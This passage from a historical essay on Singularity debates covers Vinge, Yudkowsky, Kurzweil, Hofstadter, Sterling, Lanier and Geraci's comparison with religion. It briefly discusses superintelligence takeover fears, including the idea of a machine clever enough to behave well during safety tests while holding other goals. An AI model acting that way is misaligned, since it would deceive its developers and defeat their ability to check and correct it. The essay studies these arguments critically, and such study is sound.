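Vinge thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile, and hoped intelligence amplification would avoid having to choose whether to ban it. He saw large numbers of people connected by the internet as a safeguard, because humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

Mike Gannis, the friend who worried about people's "bloody baggage", joked that there was only one person he would trust to become a god first, and patted himself on the chest. Bostrom's scenario of a takeover by an enhanced upload reflects the same fear, that whoever gained such power first might not be trustworthy. Vinge's answer was to spread the benefits as widely as possible, but that conflicts with Joy's warning, since it would also give more power to the next Kaczynski.

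Yudkowsky had considered amplification before he specialised in AI. In a December 2002 message that a reader quotes below the 2008 essay, he offered his ideas to anyone who would fund the research with at least $100 million a year and could solve the legal problems with the US drug regulator. Nobody took up the offer, and computers kept getting faster.

Bill McKibben rejected the aim itself. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of his 2006 Summit talk as "Being good enough", and he had made the case at length in his 2003 book *Enough*. He accepted medicine that cures the sick, but opposed engineering healthy children to be cleverer or stronger. He argued that a runner whose parents had bought her better muscles could never know how much of her performance was her own. He also thought that limits, including death, help give human lives meaning,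 and that people in rich countries already had enough.

This objection would stand even if the technology were perfectly safe, so neither Friendly AI nor a better immune system would resolve it. Kurzweil's reply to Joy is more relevant. He asked how many people would want to go back two centuries, to lives that were short, poor and full of disease. Presumably some people then also thought that life was good enough. McKibben could answer that cures and enhancements differ, but the line between them is hard to draw for ageing, which is normal but kills most people.

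He did offer examples of societies that had rejected some technologies. The Amish decide which machines to accept, and Japan largely gave up guns for more than two centuries. The Japanese case shows that relinquishment can last a long time, but also that it is vulnerable to outsiders. Japan's rulers could manage without guns while they kept foreigners out, but that isolation began to end when American warships arrived in 1853.

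### The call for a halt

Yudkowsky has since become the best-known advocate of relinquishing superintelligent AI. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. You On AI Field Guide's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes this as the logical endpoint of a position he had been developing for twenty years. That description fits his views about machines' goals, but he had reversed his position on policy. In the *Principles*, he had compared suppressing technology to steering a car by shooting out the tyres.

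Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, updates the argument for modern AI. Companies train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can yet inspect the model to find out what goals it has learned. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, though people later invented sweeteners that provide none. They expect a superintelligence's goals to differ just as much from what its makers intended, and they expect it to pursue those goals at humanity's expense and win. They want an international treaty that would put even fairly small collections of advanced chips under supervision. In the meantime, they suggest making people smarter as one way to solve the problem, a return for Yudkowsky to the approach Vinge preferred.

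Such a treaty would be easier to police than Joy's, since only a few companies can make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Its weak point is software. If researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, a fixed limit on chips will restrain AI less each year, and inspectors cannot measure those improvements the way they can count chips.

The philosopher William MacAskill replied that the book leans too heavily on the comparison with evolution and treats any flaw in a machine's goals as catastrophic. Developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it, none of which evolution could do. These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is certain, but they are less reassuring if a machine is clever enough to behave well during the tests. *varieties of doom*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AIs will probably understand what people mean by their instructions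 before they become superintelligent. A commenter answered that Bostrom had already allowed for this in 2014, and that the problem was whether the machine would care what people meant.

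## Did researchers and philosophers think such machines could be built?

Arguments about controlling a superintelligent machine assume that someone can build one, but AI researchers in the 2000s disagreed widely about whether anyone could. In October 2000 Carnegie Mellon University opened a new computer centre with a one-day conference about the year 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* described the panel as mostly "true believers", who expected computers to match or surpass human reasoning within 50 years. They argued mainly about whether the machines would obey.

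Kurzweil thought other researchers were coming to agree with him. In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. They voted on when a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil discussed the vote that November in a debate at MIT, transcribed in KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). He said the answers formed a bell curve around 50 years, whereas the experts at Stanford in 2000 had predicted hundreds of years.

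Participants at the anniversary conference were much more pessimistic when asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports that 41 per cent of the 123 who answered chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". This is a harder test than holding a convincing conversation, so both results may be accurate. But with so many answering "never", the group as a whole had not accepted Kurzweil's view.

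Some researchers took the idea seriously without worrying much about it. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) imagined that his laboratory finished a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and left the computers on while everyone celebrated. If the machine ran a million times faster than a person, it would have had more than 8,200 years to think by noon on Monday. Kuipers was not very worried because he guessed that it would most likely have gone insane from boredom.

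### Fast hardware and slow theory

John Holland told the Stanford symposium in 2000 that people understood intelligence only very slightly and would not get far without much better theory. He compared machine intelligence with fusion power, which everyone agreed would be very good to have. Scientists had worked on fusion for five decades and spent billions, but he thought they had still not got very far because their theory was not good enough.

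The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicists, who had understood the fusion reaction since the 1930s but struggled to hold a very hot, turbulent gas in place for long enough. AI researchers in 2000 were arguably worse off, since they had not agreed on what they were trying to produce or how to produce it.

Holland also doubted that software was improving anywhere near as fast as chips, according to notes on the Ceptual Institute website. He pointed out that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go. Kurzweil had said that something like Moore's Law applied to software too, but when Holland asked him about it, Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for programmers.

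Kurzweil's fuller answer was that engineers would copy the brain's software. He told the MIT audience about an argument with Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher who had doubted that a model of the visual cortex would help anyone build artificial vision. Kurzweil replied that imitating the early stages of human hearing had already greatly improved speech recognition. By Kurzweil's account, Poggio later told him he had been right. Chao and Aggarwal noted that in 2006 Kurzweil also told AI researchers they could get good results by using findings from brain science without understanding how they worked.

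John Koza, who was on the Stanford panel with Holland, had measured how much computing it takes to learn something. He estimated that the brain has 10¹² connections, each performing a thousand operations a second, and called one second of this activity, or 10¹⁵ operations, a "brain-second". His experiments in evolving programs began to give results comparable to human performance when they used one to three brain-seconds. Koza saw this as an obstacle, because even a tiny piece of human ability took so much computing. Kurzweil answered that a program has to learn something only once, and after that anyone can copy it.

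Both men had a point, but Koza's result suggests a gap in Holland's argument. With enough computing power, a search can find solutions that its programmer would not have known how to write. Holland had good reason to know this, since his own genetic algorithms work that way.

By 2007, many people trying to build general AI no longer expected to specify every detail in advance. Bailey found that most of those at that year's Summit rejected the idea. Sam Adams of IBM, whose Joshua Blue project aimed to match the abilities of a three-year-old, thought a machine would have to learn as a child does. Ben Goertzel wanted to release AI babies into the virtual world *Second Life*, where residents could play with and teach them.

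They were right about learning, but the machines that succeeded had nothing like a childhood. Companies trained large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and the networks learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning that nobody had set down as a theory. Researchers did need new ideas, notably the transformer of 2017, a network design that can process each word using the other words in a passage. But these were ideas about how to train a machine, and they fell far short of a theory of intelligence.

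So Holland was right that faster chips would not be enough, but he wrongly assumed that people had to understand intelligence before they could produce it. Understanding still lags well behind the ability to build these systems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

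In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers. About three quarters thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is close to Holland's position, though he was talking about hardware rather than current methods. Models have improved so much since the survey that the same people might now answer differently.

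Holland's lizard example has proved more accurate than his comparison with fusion. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but nobody has yet built a robot that can look after itself as a lizard does. Rodney Brooks suggests one reason in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Companies are trying to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people, but much of the skill depends on touch, and nobody has collected touch data on the scale of written text. If he is right, learning from data can replace theory only where the data exist.

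### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a Long Now seminar that February, describes what the world would look like if nobody ever worked out how to "do the software". He still calls the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he thinks a good science-fiction writer should consider alternatives, and he finds this one plausible.

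Vinge had sketched some symptoms of such a failure in 2005, and in his notes each one leads to the next. Large projects that try to use better hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until the only option is to abandon them. He said this had already happened at the FBI and the US tax service. Automation makes some failures worse. A human air traffic controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

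Customers then stop asking for faster chips that they cannot use. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though engineers have reached no obvious physical limit. Materials research stagnates too, partly because it depends on new computers. Data storage stalls last because its structure is so simple. People are left with excellent entertainment and huge databases, "but without software to properly exploit them". Neither human-level AI nor molecular nanotechnology arrives, and in 2040 elderly nerds wander around their care homes asking where the Singularity is.

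Vinge saw some comfort in this. Human minds might catch up with discoveries they had been too busy to make, and programmers might finally rewrite a century of bad software, though he doubted they would. But a world without a Singularity would still have nuclear weapons. In one of his scenarios, environmental stress revives the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and a war ends civilisation in one "bad afternoon". In another, a smaller population lives well for thousands of years, partly because people stay young into great old age and so take a personal interest in the distant future. In a third, which he found more plausible, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He mainly recommended establishing self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth.

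Vinge's description of failure is unusually useful because people can check for each symptom. Programmers still abandon big conventional projects, but otherwise the opposite happened. AI companies have bought enormous numbers of advanced chips because they found software that improves with more of them. They trained their models on the text of the web, which was among the databases Vinge expected to lie idle. AI models now write some software too.

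### Intelligence without a mind

Rodney Brooks, who moderated the MIT debate of 30 November 2006, framed it around whether engineers could build conscious machines or only "superintelligent zombies", which would act intelligently without being conscious. Hofstadter had left this question off his Stanford programme in 2000. David Gelernter, who thought it essential, opened by promising to be as unpopular as he could.

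Kurzweil began by separating two meanings of "consciousness". The first is apparent consciousness, which means behaving as conscious beings do. He thought a machine would need this to pass the Turing test, because it would have to master human emotion, which he called the cutting edge of intelligence. The second is subjective experience. He said nobody could build a detector for it without building in a philosophical assumption. For example, the philosopher John Searle would check that the machine was releasing human neurotransmitters, while his rival Daniel Dennett would check that it could reflect on itself.

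Gelernter's main argument started from the fact that a program can run on any sort of computer, and that a person can also run it by following the instructions one at a time. He could imagine doing this with any program, and he saw no reason why a second consciousness should appear "floating in the air someplace" as he worked. He argued that a brain is different because nobody can separate its program from its tissue and run it somewhere else.

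This is close to Searle's "Chinese room". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers satisfy the people outside, but he doesn't understand what he writes. Kurzweil objected that such stories make the task look smaller than it is. He argued that a program that could do this would have to rival the brain's 100 trillion connections, all working at once, and that consciousness might emerge from that complexity. Gelernter replied that working in parallel adds only speed, since one old PC can imitate any number of processors given enough time.

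Gelernter was right about parallel processing, but the size of the computation weakens his thought experiment. He defended it on the ground that everyone has worked through a procedure by hand. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At one calculation a second, a person would need more than 300 million years to reproduce a single second of thought, and nobody has experience of a procedure that long. If the work did produce a mind, the person doing it might not notice, just as a neuron is unaware of the mind it belongs to. Gelernter therefore did not show that software cannot be conscious, though Kurzweil's appeal to complexity gave little reason to think that it can.

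Gelernter thought consciousness might depend on what brains are made of, and used the story of ultramarine to explain why. Painters once had to get this blue pigment from lapis lazuli, which made it as expensive as gold leaf. People wanted a substitute for centuries, but chemists could not promise that there was one until a French team made it. Gelernter dated this to the late 19th century, but it happened in the 1820s. He concluded that anyone who can make consciousness from something else should go ahead, but should not assume in advance that it is possible. The story supports his view even better than he seems to have realised, because synthetic ultramarine is essentially the same compound as the natural pigment, so the chemists succeeded by reproducing its chemistry.

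When Gelernter returned to chemistry during the audience's questions, Kurzweil answered that computers can simulate it. He claimed that they could already accurately simulate how any chain of amino acids folds into a protein, which was untrue in 2006. Gelernter said that such a simulation produces no protein, just as nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. Kurzweil replied that a simulation of creativity produces real ideas. This was his best point of the evening, because a good enough simulation of a process that produces information also produces that information.

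Gelernter also used Turing's example of a computer that might say it likes strawberries. The computer has never eaten or liked anything, he argued, so its words have no meaning behind them. Kurzweil countered that a neuron only shuffles chemicals and understands nothing either, so by the same reasoning people would not understand what they say. Gelernter returned to his distinction between software and brains, saying that a program can be copied to a million machines, whereas a mind is tied to its own brain. Kurzweil thought this was just a limitation of brains, which lack "quick downloading ports".

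Before taking questions from the audience, Brooks had asked each man what would change his mind. Neither answered, though Gelernter explained why he could not. He knew of no general test, and said that people recognise other minds by their similarity to themselves, which would not help with something radically different. Kurzweil had already predicted that people would end up believing the machines, because the machines would be clever and would "get mad at us" if we didn't.

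An audience member suggested asking machines whether they had an inner life. He said they would have no reason to lie unless someone had programmed them to. Neither speaker thought this would work, since characters in video games already claimed to be angry or sad. Asking works no better now, because a language model is trained on many human descriptions of inner life and could produce convincing ones whether or not it had an inner life.

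Gelernter had conceded in his opening remarks that a program could produce "powerful unconscious intelligence", which is most of what such machines would need to transform the world. Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better machine, but that machine need not be conscious. An unconscious machine could also cure a disease or kill everyone. Gelernter had a separate doubt about performance. He thought researchers were neglecting the looser kinds of thought, from daydreaming to the edge of sleep, in which people notice analogies. But he saw no reason why software could not simulate those as well, if researchers tried.

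The objection matters much more for Kurzweil's promises than for his forecasts. If Gelernter was right, a person who tried to move their mind into a computer would die and leave behind a convincing copy. The objection also affects how people should treat the machines, because only something that can feel can suffer.

Philosophers and scientists have not settled the question. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, defends a view close to Gelernter's in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that nobody can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as they can with a computer. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), propose checking a machine for the features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness.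 This method is more systematic than anything in the MIT debate, but its results can be only as reliable as the theories, which disagree with one another.

### Good ideas mixed with rubbish

Hofstadter had always held that a mind could run on silicon as easily as on neurons, a premise that Gelernter rejected. But in a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he called the books of Kurzweil and Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", and he found the two very hard to separate because the writers were clever. He also complained that nobody seemed to be asking whether any of this would be good.

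At the 2006 Summit he spoke straight after Kurzweil. He used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds, as the investor Steve Jurvetson wrote the next day in *short attention span theater* (2006). He doubted the short timescales and the claims about immortality, according to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blog post about the talk. But it worried him that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor made serious arguments against them. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), written by someone in the audience, said his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

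Hofstadter thought such machines were unlikely for at least a century or two, according to *The Year Was 2006*, an essay on that year in AI. He wondered whether, if he was wrong, people would end up in a zoo, die out or live alongside the machines much as ants live alongside people. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might have nanobots, superintelligent AI, uploaded brains and eternal life within a century, but thought these less likely than nerds commonly supposed.

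Such a bundle can never be more likely to come true than any one of its parts. Suppose a forecast has five parts, and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true if the earlier ones do. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Yet people often find a detailed story more convincing than a plain one. In the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked what Yudkowsky's chances were of becoming a superintelligent cyborg. Yudkowsky asked why Horgan had added the cyborg, and gave an example from a forecasting congress in 1982. One group of experts there gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic breakdown than another group gave to a diplomatic breakdown alone.

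The same rule limits Hofstadter's complaint. Adding a wild claim to a set of sensible ones makes it less likely that all of them are true, but it does not make the sensible ones less likely. Someone who dismissed thinking machines because Kurzweil also promised immortality was making a mistake too. Hofstadter did not dismiss them, but he thought machine intelligence was a century or more away.

Hofstadter was open about not wanting machines to approach human intelligence sooner. *Hofstadter on AI* quotes an interview in which he said that if researchers had come anywhere close in 30 years, he would have feared "that our minds and souls were not deep". He preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid", according to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*. This preference gives readers some reason to discount his confidence about the date, though it does not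 make his arguments wrong.

In private Hofstadter was less sure. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that only a generally intelligent program could beat every human at chess, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. A composing program by David Cope upset him more. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a mazurka by Chopin and one by the program, and many of the teachers there thought the program's piece was the Chopin. His former student Melanie Mitchell, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), describes him telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He feared that human creativity would turn out to be a "bag of tricks".

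Large language models completed Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind about AI. In a 2023 interview, he said that human beings might soon be eclipsed by something as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches. When the interviewer called this interesting, he replied, "I think it's terrifying. I hate it." *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces the exchange. He also told a *New York Times* columnist that people would soon have to grant such machines some degree of consciousness.

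The models' design surprised him most. He had spent his career arguing that deep thought needs loops in which a system reflects on itself, but signals pass through the network in only one direction as it produces each word. The models do have a loop of a kind, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next, though it is much simpler than anything he had in mind.

His reversal is better evidence than most changes of opinion, because his theory had ruled something out and he said so when it happened. It does not show that his new fears are correct. Mitchell had heard them for years and still thought human-level intelligence was a much harder problem than he did. His older complaint about the mixture has held up. Nobody has uploaded a mind or abolished death, but machines can now reason in ordinary language, so the claim about thinking machines deserved more credit than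 he gave it in 2006.

### Balloons over Paris

Rodney Brooks, who gave the opening talk at the 2007 Summit, objected less to the idea of such machines than to how people pictured the world around them. Corwin (2007) reports in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that Brooks said people who saw the first hot-air balloons over Paris in 1783 could not have foreseen complaints about aircraft noise. Brooks expected the world to change a great deal before general intelligence appeared, whereas Hollywood takes today's world and adds one new thing. He expected people to change too, since many would have brain implants. The science-fiction blogger goatchurch (2007) pointed out in *The Panasonic Professor* that Brooks was careful to say "when", not "if".

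Brooks thought an AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as a Boeing 747 was to be built by accident in someone's back yard. He also offered what he called a reality check, that people might not be clever enough to build one. Yudkowsky rejected the broader idea that people cannot make anything cleverer than themselves. He told Horgan that if it were true, natural selection could not have produced humans, and "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

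The 747 comparison is half right. Companies deliberately spent billions of dollars building today's models, but they did not design each ability, and some abilities surprised them. Brooks was also right that a forecaster should not change one thing and leave the rest of the world the same. He was less accurate about what would change first, since the models reached people who still had no implants, at a time when most household robots were vacuum cleaners.

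### A theory of the brain

John Horgan complained to Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads in June 2008 that neuroscience had no theory of the brain. Researchers had collected a huge amount of detail about neurons, he said, but could not explain how it added up to thought. In an issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted to the Singularity that month, he also argued that recreating consciousness in a computer was too difficult to happen any time soon, according to *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008).

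This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Kurzweil, plans to build a mind by copying a brain. It is much less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who regarded AI as a software problem. He did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms from neuroscience, any more than he would have expected the first aeroplanes to look like birds. Horgan later admitted that their conversation had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky also denied that ignorance favours the sceptic, arguing that if nobody knows how far away something is, they should consider a wide range of dates, including early ones.

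Horgan's description of neuroscience is still fair. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about half a billion connections in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. Theories of consciousness are no more advanced. The same year, the Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* on an experiment with 256 people that tested two leading theories against each other and contradicted important predictions of both. One was integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, who had written for the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as Horgan.

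None of this stopped engineers from building machines that converse, write programs and solve problems. Their networks took very little from the brain beyond the loose idea of many simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with learning. Yudkowsky was right that nobody needed a theory of the brain, but he had expected the builders to succeed through deep insights into how intelligence works, and they succeeded without most of those insights.

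## Was Singularitarianism a religion?

Horgan called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war, inequality and climate change. Other critics said more bluntly that the Singularitarians had reinvented religion for people who like computers.

### The Rapture of the Nerds

In evangelical Christianity, the Rapture is when Christ will take living believers up to heaven without their dying. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod applied the word to the Singularity in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a space adventure set partly in a socialist utopia. Cosma Shalizi's review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, quotes his phrase as "the Rapture for nerds". Robin Hanson told the Extropians' list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" in the novel (Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*). People who repeat the joke tend to leave out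 that the nerds in the novel were right and the Singularity happened.

The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later used "The Rapture of the Nerds" as the title of a joint book. In his note to *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), Doctorow admits that they "nicked" it from MacLeod. He used the phrase again in a 2007 Boing Boing post in which he recalled speaking at the first Singularity Summit, so it was not only an outsiders' insult.

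The comparison to religion rests on four claims about the Singularitarians: they expected a transformation soon, they expected it to end death, they thought it would save their own community, and they had a date for it. The first two fit Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky in 2000, very well. The last fits Kurzweil and Vinge, but Yudkowsky later denied that anyone could use a graph to predict when AI would arrive.

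The comparison with religion is weakest on the idea of a saved community. The Rapture leaves unbelievers behind, whereas the *Principles* required every Singularitarian to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky expected people's ideologies to affect the forces involved no more than ripples on a pond affect a tidal wave. Kurzweil came a little closer to the Rapture in a book of health advice he wrote with the doctor Terry Grossman, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Readers who followed the advice were supposed to have a better chance of surviving until the technology arrived.

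### Sterling at Fort Mason

Bruce Sterling gave his Long Now seminar, "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", in San Francisco on 11 June 2004. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he treated the Singularity both as a real threat and as a fantasy that deserved to be taken apart.

Sterling called the Singularity an "end-of-history notion" that, like most of them, was "showing its age". He joked that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible, but this was premature, because Vinge had allowed until 2030. Sterling also argued that computer networks had sped up wildly while water networks had not, and water was running short. The Singularity felt to him like a leftover from the dot-com bubble, with no business model. He made a stronger point about Vinge's alternative scenario, in which superhuman minds never came and there was a glut of unabsorbed technical riches.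 Sterling thought that was a great description of the present.

He also complained that nobody had defined "intelligence". If you fail to define your terms, he said, "it is very easy to divide by zero" and reach infinite speed. He thought intellectuals loved the idea because it implied that they would be godlike if they were only more like themselves. The idea is flattering, but Good's argument does not need a general definition of intelligence. It requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and engineers can test for that. The missing definition matters more for the claim that such a machine would then be better at everything else.

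Sterling looked for earlier "singularities" and found the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb was sudden and seemed to open a hopeful new era, but it was not "our friend" and became one problem among many. LSD makes people feel that the world has changed, but by 2004 it had nearly disappeared. Viruses multiply exponentially, but the internet kept working. These are good examples of disappointing revolutions, but none of the three could design a better version of itself.

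He sorted people's reactions to the Singularity into five kinds:

- Most people did not know about it and did not care.
- Transhumanists looked forward to becoming superhuman.
- Passive Singularitarians waited for it to happen. Sterling gave them the label "the Rapture of the Nerds".
- Terrified millennialists flapped their hands, but their numbers were falling. He thought them too fashionable to fear the same apocalypse for long.
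- The resistance, which included Bill Joy, wanted to relinquish selected technologies.

Sterling had some sympathy with the resistance, because he worried about "human cognition becoming industrialized". Yudkowsky does not fit well anywhere on his list, because he was working for the Singularity and by 2004 was also afraid of it. Sterling said supporters did not bother with voters, fundraising or the press because they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph". That was unfair to the Singularity Institute, which was a registered charity and held its first Summit two years later. He compared the supporters with virus writers, who were loosely organised, passionate, basically gentle and easy to round up.

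Sterling expected that if a Singularity came, the people living through it would find most things banal. He thought there would be several, on different schedules, and that people would still die. He suggested three ways a society might slow a runaway technology. It could honour scientists for restraint rather than for dangerous discoveries, with a "Relinquishment Nobel". It could let business destroy the prestige of science, leaving researchers as mercenaries and "put-upon Dilberts". Or the technology might level a few cities, after which a world government would watch everyone and imprison suspect scientists.

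The Relinquishment Nobel has a near precedent in Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. Commerce, however, has greatly sped up AI research. Sterling conceded that commercialised science would still be dangerous, but he did not foresee how much money it would attract.

He still praised Vinge, saying that a science-fiction writer does better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". He most disliked the idea of a final event. He said people need a vision of what comes next and the knowledge that more will happen after that.

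### Lanier's six beliefs

Jaron Lanier had made a more systematic attack four years earlier. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, described a dogma that he thought many of his friends and colleagues in computing shared, and called it "cybernetic totalism". It consisted of six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
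3. Subjective experience does not exist or does not matter.
4. Darwinian evolution, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will make information systems better as well as bigger.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will overwhelm everything else, people included, perhaps in about 2020.

Lanier called the sixth belief an "eschatology", the theological term for a doctrine of last things. He accused its followers of believing in "historical predestination", as Marxists had. But most of his case against the belief was about engineering, and he asked readers to judge it separately from his other arguments.

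Lanier wrote that software "breaks before it bends". Ten years earlier his laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and his new one, though hugely faster, had to run overnight. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, a computer that is 100 times faster but holds 100 times as much data will take 100 times as long to do the job. Lanier also thought that whatever changes quickly in a complex system cannot change very much. Germs soon adapt to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In the same way, a program might adjust itself quickly and still be unable to rewrite its own foundations.

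Lanier expected bad software to turn the Earth into "a planet of helpdesks". This was a fair description of programs that people write line by line, but neural networks are much more flexible. A chatbot, for example, can usually understand a misspelt question. Neural networks also improved greatly as hardware grew, so the fifth belief has done better than Lanier expected.

Lanier imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around whatever deserves to be treated as an equal. He left computers outside his own circle and acknowledged that this decision ultimately rested on faith. This weakens his accusation, because if nobody can settle the question without faith, a person who puts computers inside the circle is no more religious than Lanier.

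In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with at least one of the six objections. He too rejected the third belief, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, though he was the best-known advocate of the sixth.

### Doctorow's question

In April 2005 Doctorow interviewed Kurzweil for *Asimov's Science Fiction*. He begins the article, "Thought Experiments" (2005), by saying he could not tell if the Singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. He observes that it has all the trappings of spirituality, including the belief that people who live right will see the day when their flesh falls away and their consciousness rises to an immortal state. He ends by suggesting that it may be both, and points to its rules for looking after the body "virtuously", its followers' worry about non-believers who get in the way, and its account of what it means to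 be human.

Those tests are too easy to pass. A campaign against smoking also tells people how to treat their bodies and complains about its opponents.

In the published interview, Kurzweil did not directly answer Doctorow's question. He came closest when he denied that the transformation would be sudden. People would merge with their technology through many small and harmless changes, he said, and "the Singularity will be gradual, smooth". His account drops the sudden transformation, which is the most Rapture-like part of the story, but still includes the end of death.

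Kurzweil also said that a person is a pattern, not a particular set of atoms. He claimed that all his particles had changed since the week before (an exaggeration, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime), so a good enough copy would still be him. This pattern, which can move from one body to another, plays much the same part in his story as the soul does in a Christian's, although he needed nothing supernatural to describe it.

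Doctorow made more progress with a technical question. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had suggested evolving programs until one of them modelled a scanned brain. Evolution requires a way to select which candidates survive, and Doctorow asked how a machine could tell which of a trillion models was most like a conscious mind. "It is a sleight of hand", Kurzweil admitted, and said his new book relied instead on understanding the brain region by region. He had changed his argument under criticism, as one would hope of someone making a technical claim.

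### Ancient apocalypses and robots

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the most thorough study of the resemblance. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly one, and expect purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci found the same elements in popular books about robots. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) draws a parallel between texts such as the Book of Revelation and four books, two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

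| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die with their bodies |
| What will end it | God, soon, according to his plan | Evolution, continued by technology, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of extremely intelligent machines |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic ones | Robotic ones, and later only virtual ones |
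| The dead | They rise again | Computers simulate them closely enough to bring them back |

The parallel is close, and Geraci notes that Kurzweil made it easier to draw by describing his work as a "spiritual quest" and referring to the need for a new religion. But the table describes only two authors. Geraci acknowledges that others in the genre disagreed with them about uploading, and he does not count Yudkowsky's writings among its principal texts. He tells us more about what Kurzweil's readers read than about the activists around the Singularity Institute.

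Geraci also interviewed researchers and users of the virtual world *Second Life*, and visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before, though many of the older staff had read Moravec. In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the apocalyptic books. The respondents were volunteers who had seen the survey on robots.net and elsewhere, and having read a book does not show that they believed it. Geraci quotes Lanier's later remark that Singularity books are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops, but his own findings suggest that roboticists, at least, were less devout.

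Whether transhumanism counts as a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists do that, but so do many novelists, philosophers and animal rights campaigners.

The Singularitarians had nothing like the revelation or rituals of the Panacea Society, a more traditional religious group in Bedford, England, which Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. The Society's members believed that their founder, Mabel Barltrop, was the daughter of God. They posted squares of linen that carried her breath to thousands of people, who put them in tap water as a cure. The last member died in 2012, having waited most of her life for Jesus to return.

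### What the believers said

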